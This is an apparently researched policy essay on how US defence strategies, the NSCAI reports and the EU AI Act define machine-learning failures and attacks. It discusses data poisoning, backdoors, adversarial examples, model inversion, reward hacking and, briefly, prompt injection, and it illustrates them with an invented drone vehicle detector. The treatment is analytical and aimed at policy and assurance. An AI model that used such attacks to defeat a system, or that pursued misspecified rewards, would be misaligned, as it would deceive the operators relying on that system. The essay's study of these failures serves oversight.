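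Broad wording is reasonable in a strategy that promises to fund research, because it leaves scientists room to choose. But if someone later copied that wording into a contract, a supplier could offer better passwords as proof of a "resilient" system. The strategy rightly calls cybersecurity a "precondition" for secure AI, since a painted roof could still fool a system whose computers are protected.

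The department also promised to consider "emergent effects", which arise when two or more systems interact. Suppose the vehicle detector sends its reports to a second program, which directs extra drones to any cluster of reports. The extra drones take more pictures, the detector makes more false reports, and the second program sends more drones. Each program behaves as it did in its own tests. Lists of machine-learning failures usually omit this hazard, and the department deserves credit for raising it.

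The word "emergent" already had more than one meaning. In the 2016 White House plan, emergent behaviour came from a single system that kept learning after deployment. The Defense Science Board had used the term for groups of machines that react to similar signals in a coordinated way, whether or not they learn. Designers often want this coordination, but the board worried that someone might induce a harmful form of it. The Pentagon's strategy extended the idea to any interacting systems and did not mention the risk of someone inducing the behaviour.

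Two other passages are more concrete than the heading and its list. The first, on the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office meant to spread AI through the department, acknowledges that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error" and gives this as a reason for quick exchange between users and researchers. Such exchange is a good way to discover distribution shift once a system is in the field. The second summarises Directive 3000.09, the department's 2012 rule on autonomous weapons, which requires weapons to work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This wording distinguishes natural conditions from enemies.

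### From a proposal to five principles

The Pentagon had promised ethical principles in its strategy, and the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers drawn largely from technology companies and universities, was already working on them. According to the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*, the board spent 15 months on the principles and consulted AI experts, current and former officials and the public. The board's *AI Principles*, published on 31 October 2019, covers both combat and non-combat uses and recommends that AI systems be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

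The department adopted the five principles on 24 February 2020. Only one of the strategy's four words, "reliable", became a principle. AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduces the official text. Under "reliable", AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and their "safety, security, and effectiveness" will "be subject to testing and assurance within those defined uses" and "across their entire life-cycles".

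This is close to the engineering sense of reliability, which also depends on stated conditions. It is also a sensible answer to distribution shift, provided that the conditions are narrow. If a detector's defined use is "vehicles on temperate farmland in summer", sending it to a desert breaks the rule. A broader definition, such as "vehicles in drone photographs", would include the desert, so testing the detector only on farmland would be inadequate.

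Two choices of wording weakened the principle. The board had proposed testing safety, security and robustness, but the department replaced robustness with effectiveness. A developer can show effectiveness with an average score under expected conditions, but showing robustness requires testing under changed conditions. Attacks still come under "security", so the new wording mainly affects testing for natural differences in conditions. The phrase "within those defined uses" also conflicts with JASON's advice to test beyond the boundary of expected behaviour, which matters because an enemy has no reason to stay within it.

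The "governable" principle is less technical. It requires engineers to design AI capabilities that "fulfill their intended functions" and can "detect and avoid unintended consequences", with a means "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". MeriTalk's *Defense Innovation Board Announces Ethical AI Guidelines* had earlier summarised the corresponding part of the board's proposal as watching for unintended harm. "Consequences" is broader than "harm" because it also covers a false report that nobody acts on.

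Of the principles, "governable" comes closest to describing specification failure, because its phrase "intended functions" refers to the users' purpose. An off switch is also useful against nearly any failure, but someone must first notice the failure, which is the hard part. A detector that reports hundreds of vehicles that aren't there attracts attention, but one that misses a truck because of an orange square on its roof reports nothing, so the operator has no odd behaviour to react to.

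Some of the other principles also help. In the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, "equitable" means taking steps to "minimize unintended bias", which bears on data quality. "Traceable" calls for auditable data sources. It is arguably the most practical of the five principles against data poisoning, because an auditor who knows where each batch of images came from can remove a hostile contractor's batch.

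The promise of testing depended on methods the department did not yet have. A RAND study of the department's position on AI had found its testing inadequate to support the performance and safety of AI systems. The study's lead author, Danielle Tarraf, called deep learning "brittle and artisanal" in remarks quoted by MeriTalk. Three years earlier, JASON had described the field as only a little beyond the craft stage.

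### The 2022 pathway and the 2023 strategy

In June 2022 the department issued its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which assigned named offices to apply the five principles. It grouped their tasks under six headings, from governance to workforce. The heading most relevant to technical failures, "warfighter trust", combines user training with testing, monitoring during use, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from operators.

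Monitoring is a standard remedy for distribution shift, so the pathway was more practical here than the principles. It is less certain that confidence measures help. The Air Force's experimental targeting program was far more confident than accurate, and the network was more confident in its answer for the altered panda image than for the original. A commander who trusted the confidence figure would have been misled in both cases, by unfamiliar data in the first and a deliberate change in the second.

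CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* proposed that the department adapt most of its vocabulary to NIST's draft terms. "Reliable" would become "reliability" and "governable" would become "safe", while "responsible" and "traceable" would stay because they reflected the department's mission. Its main argument was that American officials would then use the same words in debates at home and abroad. The change would also have helped engineers, because "reliability", unlike "governable", has an established meaning.

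The department's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, released in November 2023, replaced the 2018 strategy and gave data quality far more prominence. It presented what AI needs as a pyramid, with quality data at the base and responsible AI at the top. The list of promised improvements in the 2018 summary had referred to data quality only indirectly, in the phrase about bias.

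The department's goals, taken from an earlier data strategy of 2020, were for data to be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. Most of these goals help people find, share and combine data. "Trustworthy" concerns whether the labels are right, and "secure" whether anyone has tampered with them. None of the seven requires the data to resemble the place where the army will use the model. The 50,000 tiles of summer farmland could meet every goal and still leave the detector unprepared for the desert, a gap JASON had warned about in 2017.

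### The 2026 strategy

The department has used the name Department of War since September 2025. On 9 January 2026 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a new AI strategy, a six-page memo mainly about speed (Department of War, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's note for contractors, describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day.

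Hegseth's 2026 memo does not use "resilient" or "reliable", two of the four words from 2018. It uses "secure" to describe data centres and the development of AI agents. "Robust" appears four times, three of them referring to vigorous competition or experimentation. The fourth is in a statement that commercial models "are becoming smarter and more robust every day". In 2018 the department had to pay researchers to achieve robustness, whereas Hegseth treats it as a trend in the products the department buys. He does not specify whether he means resistance to attack, performance in new conditions or both.

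Hegseth's memo also tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", a phrase that the 2018 summary lacked. The memo does not define the term, but in AI research, alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers intend. On that reading, Hegseth was telling officials to tolerate some imperfect alignment, including badly specified goals. He argues that military AI will remain a race in which the faster side wins, but the memo gives no way to compare the two risks for a particular system.

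Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate mentions testing ambiguously. He may have wanted to remove obstacles that slow testing down, or he may have considered testing itself an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from statute, so its members' reading of the list could strongly affect whether they waive testing requirements.

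Commercial suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. JASON had also wanted systems that are easy to update, because models need periodic retraining. But it had warned that networks trained differently for the same job may give different results in rare cases, and a month leaves little time to find those cases before the next model arrives.

Part of the memo matches the older advice. Hegseth asked for continuous field experiments, with operator feedback within days, and the Defense Science Board had also urged early and repeated testing with users. Such trials should expose distribution shift quickly if units run them in varied conditions. They are much less likely to expose a backdoor, or a painted pattern that an enemy is saving for a war.

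The emphasis moved from data quality to data access. Components had 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, and an office that refuses a request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. The memo sets no test of whether the data are accurate, representative or free of tampering. It does require measures of deployment speed, use, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models.

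Hegseth's memo gives a new account of "Responsible AI" that includes objectivity. He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Neither point concerns safety, security or effectiveness, which the department promised to test in its 2020 text. The memo does not repeal or mention the five principles, but in it Hegseth orders the chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with its directives. The Department of Defense press release announcing the principles, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, now carries a notice that it belongs to a "historical collection" and may be outdated. An archive could put that notice on any old press release, so it does not settle whether the principles still apply.

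## Who carried the technical terms into official documents, and why did the terms change?

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15 members, who included executives from Oracle, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The commission delivered its final report on 1 March 2021 and closed that October. Its documents are useful for tracing how technical terms entered official language, because it published much of the same material in a memo of July 2020, a draft of January 2021 and the final report. Some of its members and staff later reissued the technical part separately.

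### Definitions from a Microsoft taxonomy

The commission's most precise text, "Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence", first appeared in July 2020 as an appendix to NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* memo. It had a short version for government leaders and the public and a long version for the people who would apply it. Both versions separate intentional failures, which an attacker causes, from unintentional ones.

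The distinction between intentional and unintentional failures comes from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy by a group from Microsoft and Harvard. It lists 11 intentional and six unintentional failures. The group wanted to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a "common vernacular", and tried an early version on Microsoft's own teams, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments. They found that software developers and lawyers often translated an unfamiliar failure into a familiar attack such as data theft.

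For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues recorded whether the attacker breaks the usual rules of access to a computer. In seven of the 11 cases, the attacker does not. For example, someone who submits an altered picture to a classifier uses it just as an honest customer would. This distinction usefully corrected the 2016 White House plan, which had filed such tricks under "cyber attacks", but the commission did not adopt it.

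It adopted the definitions almost word for word. In both documents, distribution shift means that a system that passed its tests in one setting is "unable to adapt to changes" elsewhere. Both describe model inversion as recovering "secret features" through "careful queries", and in both, a supply-chain attack happens when someone downloads a model. These matches are close enough to leave little doubt that it took the wording from the other document.

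The terms "reward hacking" and "distributional shift" come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Siva Kumar and colleagues cite. The 2016 White House plan also cited the paper but used neither term. The terms first appeared in the body of an official text four years later, by way of a software company.

The commission's choice of examples is odd for a military reader. Both versions list data poisoning, model inversion and supply-chain attacks as intentional failures, but omit adversarial examples, which come first in the Microsoft list and which an enemy could make with paint. The long version explains them only in a footnote. The long version also lists "natural adversarial examples" among the unintentional failures, but these are ordinary pictures that happen to fool a model.

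A Pentagon term later replaced one of the borrowed ones. The July 2020 memo advised agencies to adopt a "security development lifecycle", the name for a routine that Microsoft developed after a computer worm struck its software in 2001. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) changed this to a "DevSecOps lifecycle", a term the Pentagon was already using for its own software.

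### Matheny and Horvitz

Jason Matheny and Eric Horvitz connect the commission with the first White House plan, published in 2016. The plan lists Matheny, then the director of IARPA, as a co-chair of the task force that prepared it. He founded CSET at Georgetown in 2019 and was one of the 15 commissioners. The plan also cites *Rise of Concerns about AI*, a 2015 article that Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, wrote with Thomas Dietterich. In June 2016, four months before the plan appeared, Horvitz spoke at a workshop on AI safety that the White House science office held with Carnegie Mellon University. He later chaired the commission's work on ethics and responsible AI, in which Matheny also took part.

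The commission's footnotes cite their earlier work. "Key Considerations" recommends risk questions that IARPA had used. It cites Horvitz's workshop talk on fail-safe technology and cites the 2015 article again for a passage on badly specified values. The final report uses an estimate from CSET that less than 1% of AI research money went to security.

This is good evidence that the drafters consulted both men's work, but it does not show who wrote which sentence. Horvitz had three co-authors on the 2021 edition, and they drew on consultations with universities, companies, civil society and federal agencies. Horvitz and the taxonomy's lead author both worked for Microsoft, so he could plausibly have introduced it. But the taxonomy was public, so anyone on the staff could have found it.

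Microsoft's influence on the passage about attacks is easier to show. The commission's statement that attacks were already affecting commercial systems is based on a Microsoft blog post. Its figure on industry's readiness comes from a Microsoft survey, and its model for a threat framework comes from Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE. Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits when governments take such attacks seriously. But the attacks are real, and NIST's later taxonomy documents several using other sources.

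### From the appendix to the chapters

NSCAI's *The Final Report* has 16 chapters of "topline conclusions", with the details in separate blueprints and appendices. It discusses machine-learning failures mainly in two chapters, which have different purposes.

The first, NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, lists "Adversarial AI" as one of five threats to the United States, alongside disinformation, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyber attacks and engineered biology. The passage on adversarial AI is fairly exact, naming evasion, data poisoning and the copying of models. It describes such attacks as "related to, but distinct from, traditional cyber activities", since they can come from any domain in which people use AI. It does not name model inversion, but the passage on personal data says agencies should look for "privacy attacks".

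The other chapter is NSCAI's Chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. It covers the whole subject in three sentences under the heading "Robust and Reliable AI". Systems make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. They are "often brittle" near the limits of what they can do, and these limits are hard to predict. They are also vulnerable to attack and can show unwanted bias.

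| Failure | "Key Considerations", July 2020 | Chapter 1 | Chapter 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | "distributional shifts", defined | Absent | "brittle" at the edges of competence |
| Adversarial example | Explained in a footnote to the long version | "evasion" | "vulnerable to attack" |
| Data poisoning | "training data poisoning attacks", defined | "data poisoning" | "vulnerable to attack" |
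| Model inversion | "model inversion", defined | "privacy attacks", under personal data | "vulnerable to attack" |
| Specification failure | "reward hacking", defined | Absent | No term |
| Poor data quality | "representativeness of data" | "biasing", as a hostile act | "unwanted bias" |
| Harmful interaction of several systems | A further kind of unintentional failure | Absent | A clause under testing |

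The chapters keep most of the appendix's technical names for attacks but drop its names for accidents. An official who read only the chapters would learn several ways an enemy could defeat the vehicle detector, but would learn only that the detector is brittle when it came to the problem in the desert. A footnote to chapter 7 does include a remedy for that problem, which is to keep records of when a system needs retesting and retraining for a different setting.

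The change happened between July 2020 and January 2021, when an appendix became a chapter, and so before the last round of editing. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) already has the same three sentences as the final chapter, under the same heading. The recommendations below them differ slightly. In the draft, system designs should limit the "worst-case consequences" of failure, and in the commission's online text of the final chapter, only the "consequences".

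Lack of space may explain part of the loss, since the passage is only three sentences long. But the July memo shows that writing for non-specialists did not require vague terms. Its short version, for leaders and the public, explains the main terms in brackets, while the long version leaves most of them to footnotes. Chapter 7 could have explained in a dozen words that a system may fail because conditions have changed, because someone has attacked it or because its objective was wrong. The commission kept the short version with the final report, listed as "Abridged" in NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints*, so readers could still find the distinctions there.

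The appendix was also unclear. It defined robustness as "resilience in real-world settings" and included resistance to attack. The chapter's heading took the word from the appendix, where it already covered both unfamiliar conditions, such as the desert, and deliberate attacks, such as the painted roof.

The final report handles "assurance" worse, because it gives the term two definitions. A note to chapter 7 uses the definition from an international engineering standard, "grounds for justified confidence" in a system. A note to chapter 1 defines "AI Assurance" as the science of protecting AI applications against attacks. Evidence that the detector works in the desert is central to assurance under the engineering definition but irrelevant under the chapter 1 definition, because desert conditions are not an attack. Chapter 1 also recommends a "National AI Assurance Framework" that deals only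 with attacks, so an agency could complete one without testing the detector in the desert.

In *AI Security*, a 2023 article drawn from their book, Siva Kumar and Anderson report that Jane Pinelis, then in charge of AI assurance at the Pentagon, preferred "justified confidence" to "trustworthiness". This change of vocabulary did make matters clearer, because engineers can put a number on confidence, whereas trust is difficult to measure. The article describes Pinelis's job as making sure that systems work as intended "even in the presence of an adversary", which is the broader of the commission's two meanings.

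### "Three of 28 organizations"

Chapter 1 supports its warning with a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had "the right tools in place to secure their ML systems". The figure comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), whose eight authors all worked for Microsoft.

They interviewed two people at each organisation, one who developed machine-learning models and one responsible for security, though at some one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten were cybersecurity firms, five worked in health care and four were government bodies; the rest included banks and a food-processing company. Most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe, and none were start-ups.

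Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues write in their introduction that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools. In their results, 22 said so and three said that they did secure their systems. The remaining three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer, but the introduction counts them among those that lacked tools. It would be fairer to say that three of 25 organisations reported securing their systems, rather than three of 28. The percentage hardly changes, but the correction matters for a report about government readiness, because at most one of the four government bodies in the sample gave a usable answer.

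The interviewers also asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Each was supposed to choose one, but the published answers add up to 29.

| Attack | Organisations that ranked it first |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10 |
| Copying ("stealing") a model | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial example, digital | 2 |
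| Adversarial example, physical | 0 |

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Tay, Microsoft's corrupted chatbot, and that physical attacks ranked last because the organisations had no cars or drones. Armies have both, so the ranking is a poor guide to which attacks a commander should worry about.

Other answers support the commission's general point better than the statistic it chose. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that the popular software libraries were already safe against such attacks. One said that attacks on machine learning seemed "futuristic" compared with phishing emails and malware.

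Later research supports this. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites 15 interviews in which practitioners described real but rudimentary attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a separate study of 72 participants, which found low awareness of security and privacy threats because developers put a working product first.

The survey covered only malicious attacks and expressly excluded distribution shift, reward hacking and naturally occurring errors, a limit the commission did not mention. The commission therefore had a striking figure for attacks but no comparable figure for accidents.

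### Four explanations of the change

Researchers in sociology, organisational communication and safety engineering have offered explanations for changes of this kind, and each makes somewhat different predictions.

Michel Callon's *Some Elements of a Sociology of Translation* (1986) follows three marine biologists who wanted to restock the scallops of Saint-Brieuc Bay in Brittany. They described the problem so that their own research became the solution. They then won over the fishermen and other scientists, and eventually spoke for all these groups and the scallops on the basis of a few delegates and a few larvae. Callon calls this process translation.

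The attack vocabulary fits Callon's account closely. The Microsoft researchers described the problem as a shortage of shared terms and tools, reported that organisations were "explicitly looking for guidance", and supplied a taxonomy. In the commission's report, 28 organisations then represented the whole economy, much as the larvae had represented the bay. Callon's account may also explain why the terms for accidents dropped out. The taxonomy included them too, but the commission was under no pressure from a survey, company or Pentagon office over distribution shift in particular. This last step is an inference, though I find no better explanation in the documents for the uneven loss of terms.

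The defence authorisation act for 2021 became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, so Congress can only have used the commission's earlier reports and memos. This contradicts Siva Kumar and Anderson's account of how the warning reached Congress, in which the final report persuaded it to provide money and the act included more than 19 of the report's recommendations. The July memo, with its careful definitions, had been public for months when the act became law.

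In *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989), Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied a zoology museum in California where trappers, amateur collectors, administrators and scientists worked together without agreeing on what the work was for. They shared specimens, maps and standard forms, which each group used in its own way. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, which are loosely defined in common use but become precise when a particular group uses them for its own work.

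"Key Considerations" has some claim to be called a boundary object. Two subcommittees of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one looking at responsible AI and the other at testing, had compared their existing practices with its recommendations, according to the January 2021 draft. The word "robust" in the chapter heading has a weaker claim. It is loose, but there is no sign that any group took it from the chapter and gave it a precise meaning of its own. Star herself complained in 2010 that people were calling anything with several interpretations a boundary object.

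Eric Eisenberg argued in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984) that people may be vague on purpose. Members of an organisation who have different aims can all agree to an unclear statement, and can later change course or deny responsibility. The commission had good reasons to want such agreement. All 15 commissioners approved the final report, and some worked for companies that sold AI services to the government.

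The drafting record only modestly supports the explanation that the commissioners made the chapter vague to reach a compromise. If they had, one might expect an earlier draft to be more precise, but the January draft was already vague. They also published the precise terms in the same report, which would be strange if precision threatened the agreement. Haste or a change of writer would explain the vagueness equally well.

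Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in safety-critical software, objected in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI developers had taken words such as "safety" from an older engineering discipline and changed their meaning. She and Sarah Myers West called this "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argued that AI companies and AI safety organisations had replaced established methods and terms with vague ones, and so lowered the standard that military systems have to meet.

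An objection from 2019 supports Khlaaf. In a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that the US military introduced in the 1940s, engineers list each way a part can fail and record the causes separately. Pai (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, pointed out that the Microsoft taxonomy mixes failure modes with their causes, and asked whether this was common. The objection is fair, because one of the taxonomy's six unintentional failures is "incomplete testing", which is something developers do and could leave any of the other failures undiscovered.

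Chapter 7 also leaves it to the people in charge to decide how much confidence in a machine is enough. The draft added that in combat it may be reasonable to use a system that offers an immediate advantage "while recognizing that it might fail". The Pentagon's system-safety standard is stricter. It sorts hazards by severity and probability, and specifies which officials may accept each level of risk.

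Yet the commission still drew on the older discipline. "Key Considerations" calls for hazard analysis and cites that same Pentagon standard, and chapter 7 takes its definition of assurance from engineers. The commission did give an established word a new meaning in chapter 1, but that meaning came from computer security and had little to do with AI safety research. Khlaaf and West write mainly about the large general-purpose models that came later, so the commission's report is at most an early and partial example of what they describe.

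### The case for broad wording

In its July 2020 memo, the commission defended high-level wording because agencies differ in their missions and in the risks they can accept, and it wanted them to have "flexibility". It gave the example of a rule about testing how several AI systems interact, which is useless for a system that works alone.

Broad terms also need less revision as new failures appear. Siva Kumar and colleagues called their taxonomy a "living document" because researchers kept finding new failures. Three years later, people began to write about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. It fits none of the taxonomy's 11 attacks well, but a rule for systems "vulnerable to attack" covers it without amendment. A closed list can do harm if a contractor treats everything missing from it as permitted.

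The best argument for postponing a precise diagnosis is that the remedies in Chapter 7 do not depend on one. The chapter recommends designs that monitor each component, respond to anomalies and limit the damage when something fails. These designs help whatever caused the detector to miss a truck.

An agency needs to know why a model failed before deciding what to repair, since training it on new desert photographs will not remove a backdoor. The official making that decision needs the appendix, and somebody has to keep it current. Horvitz and colleagues called their recommended practices "a floor, rather than a ceiling" and expected them to change, but the commission closed two months after they republished the text.

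## How did the European Union, Britain, NATO and China describe them?

American officials could leave "robust" undefined because their strategies and principles bound nobody outside government. The European Union put the word into law in the AI Act of 2024, which lets authorities fine a company whose system is not robust enough. The strategies and guidance that Britain, NATO and China issued are more like the American documents, though some of their wording is more exact.

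### How the EU separated robustness from cybersecurity

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including "technical robustness and safety". An earlier draft had listed robustness and safety separately. CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge University, had advised the group to keep them as "stand-alone requirements", but the group merged them. CSER said robust systems had to be secure and able to cope with errors, while safe ones had to avoid harming users, resources or the environment.

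PANELFIT, a European project on data protection in research, lists the four parts of the merged requirement: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. Natural changes in conditions have no heading of their own. PANELFIT's *Checklist*, which follows the guidelines, puts the question of how a system behaves in "unexpected situations and environments" under resilience to attack, beside "data pollution" and cyber-attacks. An engineer who skipped that heading because nobody was expected to attack the vehicle detector would have missed the question that would have led them to test it in the desert.

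The Commission later moved attacks from robustness to cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces the change through the drafts. The Commission's 2020 white paper still placed resilience to attack under "robustness and accuracy". Its first draft of the law, in April 2021, was the first official document to treat accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately and to place attacks under cybersecurity. The EU had passed a Cybersecurity Act in 2019, so the drafters may have wanted to connect the new law to an existing certification system.

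Some of the older meaning remains in the final Act. Recital 27, in the explanatory preamble, describes technical robustness as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance.

### Errors in one paragraph, attacks in the next

Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes medical devices and software for assessing a person's credit. The army's vehicle detector is not high-risk, for reasons explained below. If its makers sold a version to a motorway operator to spot broken-down cars and close the lane, that version would be high-risk, because it would be a safety component for managing road traffic.

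The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within itself or in its environment. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised people who exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

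Paragraphs 4 and 5 are more clearly divided than the categories in any of the American strategies. Snow on the motorway falls under paragraph 4, and a pattern on a car roof that hides the car from the detector falls under paragraph 5. But the wording of paragraph 4 suits a broken machine better than a trained model in an unfamiliar place, since snow is not an error or a fault. The preamble's addition of "unexpected situations", reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 75 Resilience of high-risk AI systems*, fits better.

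Paragraph 4 says that robustness may come from "technical redundancy solutions", such as backups and fail-safe plans, an idea that also comes from ordinary engineering. A second computer helps if the first one overheats, but if both run the same model, both will miss the same cars in the snow. The backup therefore has to work differently, for example by using radar.

The two paragraphs also set different standards. Nolte and colleagues point out that a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks, which suggests a stricter duty for robustness. They explain that the maker can mostly control errors but not attackers. This is convincing for software faults but less so for distribution shift, because a company can't control changes in conditions such as the weather. It does decide where its product may be used, though, and that may be enough to justify the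 stricter duty.

The Cybersecurity Act adds a further difficulty because it counts unintentional events as cyber threats. Under the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can serve as proof of cybersecurity, to the extent that the certificate covers the requirements of Article 15. A company could therefore use a certificate that covers accidents to satisfy a paragraph of the AI Act about attacks.

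### "Model flaws" in a list of attacks

Paragraph 5 ends with a list of weaknesses specific to AI: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components), "adversarial examples or model evasion", confidentiality attacks (which would include model inversion), and "model flaws". The list does not include backdoors, but planting one requires poisoning either the data or a component.

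The other items are things an attacker does, but a flaw is a property of the model. Nolte and colleagues write that the term "lacks an established counterpart in the ML literature". In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but an adversarial example works even against a model that engineers have built and trained correctly.

Nolte and colleagues propose reading "model flaws" as flaws that let someone exploit a weakness specific to AI. This keeps the term within cybersecurity, where the drafters put it. A broader reading would include the motorway detector's weakness in snow, so the paragraph on attacks would also cover an ordinary accident. The narrower reading is better, though the boundary is hard to draw in practice. For example, researchers in the TrojAI programme found that some models have weaknesses that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. "Model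 flaw" describes these fairly well, but nothing indicates that the drafters had them in mind.

Nolte and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which the trained model is replaced with rules written by people. If the weakness disappears, it is specific to AI. Vulnerability to a pattern computed to fool one neural network would meet this condition, but vulnerability to a grey tarpaulin that hides a car from any camera would not, although a driver might use either for the same purpose.

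### Terms without definitions

The Act does not define robustness, and Nolte and colleagues find several other gaps in Article 15. The article requires systems to perform "consistently" but does not specify how to measure consistency. Engineers might use the variance of a score over time, but by that measure a detector that misses exactly 26% of vehicles every month is perfectly consistent. The Act also uses both "lifecycle" and "lifetime" without explaining whether they differ.

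The choice of metric matters more. Engineers often measure robustness as the loss of accuracy between normal and altered conditions, and the Act leaves the measure of accuracy to the company. In the invented example, the detector found 96% of vehicles on farmland and 74% in the desert, a loss of 22 points. Now suppose that one tile in 20 contains a vehicle, and that the detector still classifies 96% of the empty tiles correctly. The share of all tiles that it gets right in the desert is then

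0.05 × 74% + 0.95 × 96% = 94.9%

By this measure the detector has lost about one point, so a company could call it robust. Nolte and colleagues warn of such "robustness hacking" and want official standards to explain how to choose the measure.

Article 15's rule on feedback loops, in which a system's output affects its later input, covers only systems that keep learning after sale. A fixed model can also cause a feedback loop. If the motorway detector closes lanes often enough, drivers may choose other roads, and the traffic in its pictures will change. Nolte and colleagues think that the general duty to perform consistently may cover such cases.

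Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that no general definition of robustness would be enough. The tester has to specify what should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what") before anyone can set a limit on the loss of performance.

They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, researchers tested a kidney cancer detector against six kinds of adversarial attack. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both groups measured the change in the same score and could reasonably report on "robustness", but neither group's test would have revealed the failure the other group was looking for.

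The two papers classify resistance to attack differently. Tamponi and colleagues treat it as a kind of robustness, as most researchers do. Nolte and colleagues match the Act's "robustness" with what researchers call non-adversarial robustness (resistance to natural shift and noise) and its "cybersecurity" with adversarial robustness. The text of the article and its drafting history support Nolte and colleagues' reading.

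The disagreement has little practical effect for high-risk systems, because their makers must deal with both. It matters for large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 55 requires cybersecurity and adversarial testing for the most powerful of these models, but Nolte and colleagues found no robustness requirement. On their reading, the maker of such a model has no explicit duty to make it withstand distribution shift unless the model is built into a high-risk system.

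Article 10 covers data quality. It requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also reflect the geographical setting in which people will use the system. The Pentagon's seven goals for data did not include that condition. The 50,000 tiles of summer farmland would not meet it if they were used for a detector meant for the desert.

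The Act has no term for specification failure, but it defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its "intended purpose". By that definition, a detector that reports 310 vehicles where there are 40 performs badly, even if it scores well on its reward function.

### The military exemption, the late standards and the new dates

The Act does not apply to the army's detector, because Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act contains the most detailed legal wording on attacks and errors in any of these documents, but that wording affects purely military systems only if a defence ministry adopts it voluntarily.

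Civilian companies do not have to comply yet either. The Commission had asked for technical standards by 30 April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July 2026. It covers how a company manages quality and does not define robustness. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

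Work on the European standard for accuracy and robustness has had to start again. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), from Serbia's standards institute, lists an earlier draft that covered both subjects, and comments on it closed in January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published by Luxembourg's government, listed a draft on transparency under the same number. Accuracy and robustness are now separate projects, and *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the starting date for both. The cybersecurity standard is further along, and its draft went out for formal comment in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

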